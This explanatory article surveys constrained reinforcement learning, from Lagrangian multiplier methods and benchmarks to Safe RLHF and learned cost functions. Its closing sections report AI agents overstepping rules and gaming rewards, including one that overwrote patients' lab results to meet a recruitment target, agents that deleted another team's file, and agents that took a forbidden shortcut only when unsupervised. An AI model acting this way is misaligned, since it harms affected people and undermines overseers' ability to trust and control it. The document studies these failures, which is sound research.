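Besides oscillating, a Lagrangian method could converge to the wrong answer. The Lagrangian gives an upper bound on the best feasible return, and in finite problems the lowest such bound is exact by linear programming duality. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the bound is also exact for continuous states and actions, which robots have, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within the limits.

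The proof relies on occupation measures. A mixture of two occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy is best under a cost limit of 2 and another under a limit of 6, some policy with a cost of at most 4 has the average of their returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which makes the duality gap zero.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the theorem still nearly holds if the network can closely approximate every policy. If the absolute differences between the network's action probabilities and the target policy's sum to at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the two occupation measures, scaled to sum to 1, differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that bound is 1, half the largest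 possible difference, so the bound is useful only when the approximation is very close.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. This conclusion probably does not apply to training a neural network. Computing each value of the dual function requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which Paternain and colleagues call intractable in general, and gradient training may settle on a poor policy. Even with the exact multiplier, training may produce a policy that breaks the limit, because such a policy can be among the best responses to that multiplier, as in the vehicle example.

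The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that must cope with the worst case in a range of possible probabilities, as a robot trained in an imperfect simulator might. It gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single set of probabilities.

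### The 2017 result reversed

Ray and colleagues trained CPO, TRPO, the related algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. They divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. A violation of 1 therefore means exceeding the limit by as much as an agent that ignores cost. These are the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
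|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian removed 98%. The Lagrangian methods also had much lower cost rates, so they did less harm during training. In 2017, by contrast, the Lagrangian method had often exceeded the limit. OpenAI described the new finding as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam was a first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the reversal.

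Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out CPO's learned failure predictor, but this probably explains only part of the reversal, because CPO had nearly met the constraints without it in the older tasks. No experiment separated the two causes. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, used three random seeds per environment, and warn against treating the scores as the best each class can do.

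The Lagrangian methods' low violations on the Doggo robot are poor evidence of safe walking, because a robot that never learns to walk to its goal has few chances to hit anything. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 on Doggo and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, compared with 0.688 for unconstrained TRPO. CPO did learn to move Doggo, with a return of 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, worse than that of unconstrained PPO. On the simple Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 with a violation of only 0.014.

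### A controller for the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treated the oscillation as a problem in control engineering. A thermostat that responds only to the accumulated error of the past will overshoot, and the usual multiplier update does just that. Engineers often use a PID controller instead, which combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. For the multiplier, these are

$$\begin{aligned}
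\Delta_k&=J_C(\pi_k)-d,\\
I_k&=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\\
D_k&=\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big),\\
\lambda_k&=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D D_k\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are called gains. When $K_P=K_D=0$, the update is the ordinary Lagrangian one. The integral term is still necessary because it keeps the penalty constant once the cost has settled at the limit.

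The proportional term tracks the current excess and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term tracks increases in cost, so it can raise the penalty before any violation. If the limit is 25 and the cost climbs from 15 to 24, then $\Delta_k=-1$ and $D_k=9$, so with equal gains the two terms together raise the penalty while the cost is still within the limit. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it does not impede the decrease.

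Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it made the penalty swing between extremes and reduced the return. Adding the proportional term kept returns high over a wide range of $K_I$, with fewer violations, for all three robots. The derivative term removed the overshoot in a Doggo task. The Doggo experiments used limits between 50 and 200, so they do not show that PID control solves Doggo at the original limit of 25.

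*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after much tuning. In its Car Goal test, PID had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 48 or more. The paper's own method, which gives the policy the remaining cost budget as an input, had an average cost of 0.2 and a slightly lower return (2.81 against 2.91).

### How much depends on tuning

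Most recent work uses Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023 as a successor to Safety Gym. It has similar navigation tasks and adds velocity tasks, in which agents earn reward for running fast and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. Spoor and colleagues used eight of its tasks to map the trade-off between return and cost. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds, then compared the best fixed multiplier with ordinary and PID multiplier updates at two cost limits.

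The effect of the cost limit on return differed greatly between tasks. In a task where the Point robot circles a track, tightening the limit from 150 to 20 reduced return only slightly, but tightening it further reduced it a lot. In a button task, return fell almost steadily as the limit tightened. No method of setting the multiplier was best throughout, and sometimes the best method changed with the limit within one task, so a benchmark that tests a single limit can give a misleading ranking. In Point Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods ended slightly or clearly over the limit.

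The comparison provides less evidence about PID itself, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains from 0.1 to 1.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, varied the derivative gain. In CarPush, 51% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit with a gain of 1, 66% with 0.1, 67% with 0.01 and 99.8% with 0.001. In CarButton, more than 99% exceeded it with every gain. Their alternative, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), starts with a temporary limit at the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real one. It also estimates how noise and policy changes are affecting the cost, and adjusts $\lambda$ to compensate.

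With PPO in CarPush, ADRC reduced the share of episodes over the limit to 42%, from 68% for the ordinary update and 62% for PID. Better tuning of PID might narrow its gap with ADRC. In some of the CarPush tests, the PID baseline has the same figures as PID with a gain of 0.01, and a gain of 1 violated the limit less often. Even with ADRC, the average cost over training was 29, above the limit of 25.

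Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. If $g$ is the excess cost, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the fraction of the excess to remove and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This resembles a proportional term with an automatic gain. Where the cost changes slowly with the network's parameters, the gradient is small and the correction is strong. Where the cost changes quickly, a gentler push avoids overshooting.

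### The highest scores in 2026

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the trouble to an abrupt switch in the multiplier $\lambda$. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so its exact minimum is at $\lambda=0$ when the cost is below the limit and at the largest allowed $\lambda$ when the cost is above it. Updating $\lambda$ in small steps avoids this jump but causes the lag.

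SDLA adds curvature so that the best $\lambda$ changes continuously, and computes this $\lambda$ from scratch for each batch of episodes. The penalty starts when the average cost plus a second average cost, which gives more weight to episodes with high returns, exceeds the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost exceeds half the limit.

On the Ant velocity task, 6.7% of updates exceeded the cost limit with SDLA, compared with 38.7% with the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO. Penalizing cost before it reaches the limit explains only part of this difference, since a variant with a fixed threshold at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates. SDLA's multiplier also changed about ten times as much per update as the ordinary one, so a steady cost does not require a steady multiplier.

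SDLA appears to have the best results so far on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only camera images. It met the average cost budget in all 18 settings, and in each one it had the highest return of any method that met the budget. PID exceeded the budget in nine settings, though never by more than 5%. SDLA had a higher return than a human baseline in six settings, four of them at lower cost, and a lower return in the other twelve.

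The lead is less clear on the velocity tasks. The table shows returns, with costs in brackets, from two separate sets of experiments at a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Ordinary update, Yu and colleagues | SDLA, Yu and colleagues | Ordinary update, Spoor and colleagues | PID, Spoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 (22.5) | 3,200 (19.7) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 (18.7) | 3,027 (19.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
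| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,682 (14.7) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d | 2,982 (13.5) | 3,147 (14.2) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |

On Hopper, the ordinary update achieved a return of 962 in one set of experiments and 1,683 in the other, where it matched SDLA. Training settings evidently matter as much here as the choice of update. SDLA's clearer advantage is that it stays further below the limit for a similar return.

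### Learning from accidents

Ray and colleagues point out that an agent with neither a model of its surroundings nor a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, a source of harm that better multiplier updates do not remove. They recommend research on agents with a memory or a model.

Reusing stored experience has not solved the problem on its own. Zhang and colleagues also tested ADRC with DDPG and TD3, which learn repeatedly from stored experience. In RacecarGoal, these versions exceeded the limit in 68% and 71% of training episodes, compared with 47% for PPO and 34% for TRPO, which discard their data after each update. Yu and colleagues combined SDLA with SAC, which also reuses stored experience. This version kept the average cost within the limit on all five velocity tasks but earned less reward than the PPO version on each.

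The early penalty in SDLA discourages costly behaviour before the average cost reaches the limit. But it relies on episodes in which the agent has already incurred some cost, and on the Swimmer task 27% of updates were still over the limit.

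## Can constraints keep advanced AI systems safe?

Better multiplier updates bring the average cost closer to its limit, but a policy within the limit can still be dangerous. Suppose a robot takes no unsafe steps in 39 episodes, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a danger zone. Its average cost is 25, exactly the limit in Safety Gym. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode has the same average cost, so both robots meet the limit.

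Assigning a higher cost to disasters can make a constraint stricter about them. If a disaster costs 1,000,000, a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode allows a disaster in at most one in 40,000 episodes. But an agent that trains for fewer episodes may never encounter a disaster, and its cost estimates will then leave disasters out.

### Limits on the worst cases

Ray and colleagues mention several extensions of the CMDP that limit something other than the average. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds a threshold $\ell$:

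$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon.$$

Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst episodes, which make up a chosen fraction of all episodes. Per-state constraints set a separate limit in every state.

The robot with one terrible episode in forty exceeds a cost of 25 in 2.5% of episodes. A chance constraint with $\varepsilon=0.02$ rules it out, but one with $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows it, however bad the fortieth episode is. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the cost of the worst episodes. The worst 5% are two in forty, and their average cost is 500, so a limit of 25 on that average would exclude this policy.

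A chance constraint fits into an ordinary CMDP in the same way as Geibel and Wysotzki's error states, by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode over the threshold and 0 to every other. The expected cost is hard to estimate when few episodes exceed the threshold. If 2% do, only those episodes provide any signal, and Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the estimate grows in inverse proportion to that percentage. Conditional value at risk has a similar problem because it uses only the worst episodes.

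Their method, Canary, instead uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost over all episodes. When $\mu$ is below $\ell$, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

For the bound to fall to 2%, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the threshold. The inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, so for most of them the bound is well above the true probability.

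Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks. They counted a run as safe if the probability of exceeding the threshold averaged at most 2% over the second half of training. CPO used the zero-or-one cost.

| Task | Safe runs, Canary | Safe runs, CPO | Return, Canary | Return, CPO | Return, unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (run on a limited battery) | 100% | 0% | 81 | 203 | 1,321 |
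| PointGoal (reach a goal among hazards) | 87% | 0% | 4.0 | 12.1 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake (cross a grid with icy tiles) | 87% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Canary was much more reliable, but its return in PointGoal was a third of CPO's and 6% of PPO's. CPO exceeded the threshold in 3% to 6% of episodes, so it missed the target by less than its share of safe runs suggests. In PointGoal, a version of CPO that limits conditional value at risk was as reliable as Canary and had a return of 6.4.

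Canary's estimates are stable only if many episodes have some cost. If a disaster comes without smaller costs beforehand, the mean and variance of the cost are as hard to estimate as the disaster's probability. Any method that learns from its own episodes has this limit, since 1,000 episodes without a disaster give 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3% per episode.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalize the agent only for cost above a budget. With a budget of 25, the robot that always takes 25 unsafe steps never exceeds it, while the other robot exceeds it by 975 in its bad episode. Much as in *Saute RL*, the policy also receives a running total of its cost. They compared several versions on a task in which the Car robot drives to a series of goals.

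| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Limit on average cost, with running total | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on excess cost, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on excess cost, trained for this budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

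The third version's return is about 9% lower than the first's, and it exceeds the budget about a third as often. This is a much better tradeoff than Canary's, although the tasks and thresholds differ. The agent still isn't guaranteed to stay within budget. Slater's condition fails because no policy can have an expected excess below zero, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, partly so that the multiplier can decrease again.

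Per-state constraints are the strictest of these alternatives. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to stay in the safe region at every step. A single multiplier works badly here because it makes the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. The method instead trains a second neural network to output a multiplier for each state. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier, since an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. To counter this, the method adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately, and trains the network towards a calculated target.

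The paper proves that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy. Neither holds in general, which is why Altman's linear program searches over occupation measures instead of policies. The paper also assumes that each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, there may be no policy that guarantees the agent never leaves the safe region.

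### Who writes the cost?

All these methods take the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues report an objection from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. These researchers argue that constraints only shift this problem to the cost function, because a designer who can write a wrong reward function can also write a wrong cost function. The agent may then be unsafe even if it meets every limit.

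Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from people. Researchers already train reward functions on human judgements, and the same techniques can produce cost functions. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling doodads, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

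The first reply is correct but incomplete, because a cost function learned from people inherits their mistakes and gaps. The second is plausible for the rule as written in a sentence. But a learned cost function is a network that detects violations in the kind of data it was trained on, and it may not detect a blow from an unfamiliar robot arm.

### Cost limits for language models

Learned costs have been used at large scale in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well. A single preference score has to combine helpfulness with harmlessness. In 2023 Dai and colleagues separated the two in Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes how they collected separate comparisons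 for each quality, then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then trained the language model to maximise the expected reward of its answers while keeping their expected cost within a limit. Training uses PPO with an adaptive multiplier, plus a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

This is the Lagrangian method from robotics with a learned cost, so it supports Ray and colleagues' first reply. It also brings back the problem of averages in a worse form. In the version that *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets out, costs can be negative, so nine very harmless answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9, for an average of 0. The limit is also harder to interpret than a number of collisions, because comparisons determine only the differences between costs. The designer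 needs other information, such as labels for which answers are safe, to decide where zero is.

Later methods change different parts of this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. That paper's own method adjusts how the model generates answers without changing its weights. One reason for developing simpler methods is that Safe RLHF has to train three models.

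Researchers also disagree about the adaptive multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control models that take images and instructions as input, and it rejects fixed penalties for much the same reasons as Achiam.

Much of the recent work on constrained language models applies constraints to properties such as correctness or the number of questions a model asks, rather than to harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. It rewarded the models for meeting a length objective and treated correctness, formatting and whole-number answers as constraints. At 7 billion parameters, correctness reached 0.887, compared with 0.768 for an earlier multi-objective method. PPO-Lagrangian, an older method, scored slightly higher at 0.891, but it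 gave longer answers and needed an additional value network. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) uses two multipliers to limit how many questions a 7-billion-parameter coding model asks and how many turns it takes. These experiments show that the optimisation works on language models of modest size, but a wrong answer in school mathematics is much easier to detect than harm.

*LACONIC* (2026), which limits the length of answers, found that a cost proportional to length made the model collapse to overly short answers, because the model kept earning credit for going further under the budget. The paper fixed this by setting the cost to zero for every answer within the budget. The fault also matters for safety, because harmless answers could offset harmful ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's excess cost has the same form as the fix and would prevent this if applied to harm.

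*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reuses the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, but for the same kind of task, scoring answers to prompts. Ray and colleagues' conjecture concerns reuse in new tasks, such as making payments or deleting files, where whether an action is harmful may depend on a rule in one company's procedures.

### Safe exploration with the wrong objective

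Even a correct cost function and its multiplier affect the policy only during training. The result is a network that behaved acceptably in the situations it met there. Soon after Safety Gym appeared, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that avoiding traps does not stop an agent from learning the wrong objective.

Hubinger gives the example of a model that was meant to find the end of a maze but has learned to find a green arrow. In a larger maze, the arrow and the end may be in different places. A model with a goal explores to pursue that goal, so exploration makes this model better at reaching the arrow. It has no reason to try both places to discover which one its designers meant. Training it to explore more safely would keep it out of traps, but it would still head for the arrow.

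Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that Hubinger had mixed two kinds of exploration. The policy explores within an episode, while an algorithm that people designed explores across episodes, and the policy's goals normally don't influence that algorithm. Safety Gym counts violations over all of training, so it measures exploration across episodes, by the designer's standard. Shah saw its constraints as a way to state the objective when the right penalty is hard to find. He also argued that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to investigate it, just as it investigates anything else worth knowing. Hubinger accepted the distinction between the two kinds of exploration but doubted that anyone knew what the right uncertainty was or how to check that an agent had it.

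Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, expected the boundary between episodes to disappear, since people learn without one. Ray put more weight on learning efficiently, because agents at the time learned to avoid walls by hitting them an enormous number of times, and an agent that learned faster would do less harm. Hubinger replied that without the boundary, an agent with a goal would by default explore only to further that goal.

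Shah's description of Safety Gym seems correct, but Hubinger's argument applies to costs as well as rewards. Suppose every danger zone in training is blue. A robot that has learned to avoid blue incurs the same cost as one that has learned to avoid danger, so the multiplier penalises both equally. Their costs differ only when they encounter a danger zone of another colour.

### Rule-breaking by current agents

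Tests of language-model agents now measure whether trained systems follow rules in unfamiliar situations. Most of these tests compare finished models without examining whether developers trained those models under constraints, so a high violation rate is not evidence that constrained training fails.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model called the other 25 patients' laboratory results data errors and overwrote them. Rates of serious violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of 25% or more. Newer models had lower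 rates than their predecessors in five model families and higher rates in four. Li and colleagues say their benchmark cannot support causal claims about training.

Where the agent finds the rule matters a great deal. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 workplace tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, and ran them on 12 models with openly available weights. The same rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to.

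| Where the rule appeared | Violations, ordinary run | Violations, agent told to persist |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. With document rules and persistence, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. These results also weaken the hope that prohibitions will transfer easily. "Do not make unauthorised payments" may apply everywhere, but an agent has to read the local procedure to learn that a payment needs two signatures, and then treat that procedure as binding.

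Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes newer models. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes an agent that was asked to free up space and deleted a file another team was still using. Low rates are evidently achievable, but the tracker's scores don't show which training methods produced them.

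Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on reward alone, in text versions of small grid worlds from 2017. In one world, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area, and the agent loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score subtracts the penalty whether or not a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 in visible reward but only 25 on the hidden score. This gap did not exist before training, and prompts that encouraged exploration did not remove it.

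Constrained training could use a cost for entering the forbidden area that applies whether or not anyone is watching, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test this. The problem in another of their worlds would be harder to fix with a cost. The agent should complete laps of a track, but the trained models stepped back and forth over one rewarded square, earning about 22 in visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score. No single step there is unsafe. The fault is in the reward, and a designer would have to anticipate this behavior to write a cost against it.
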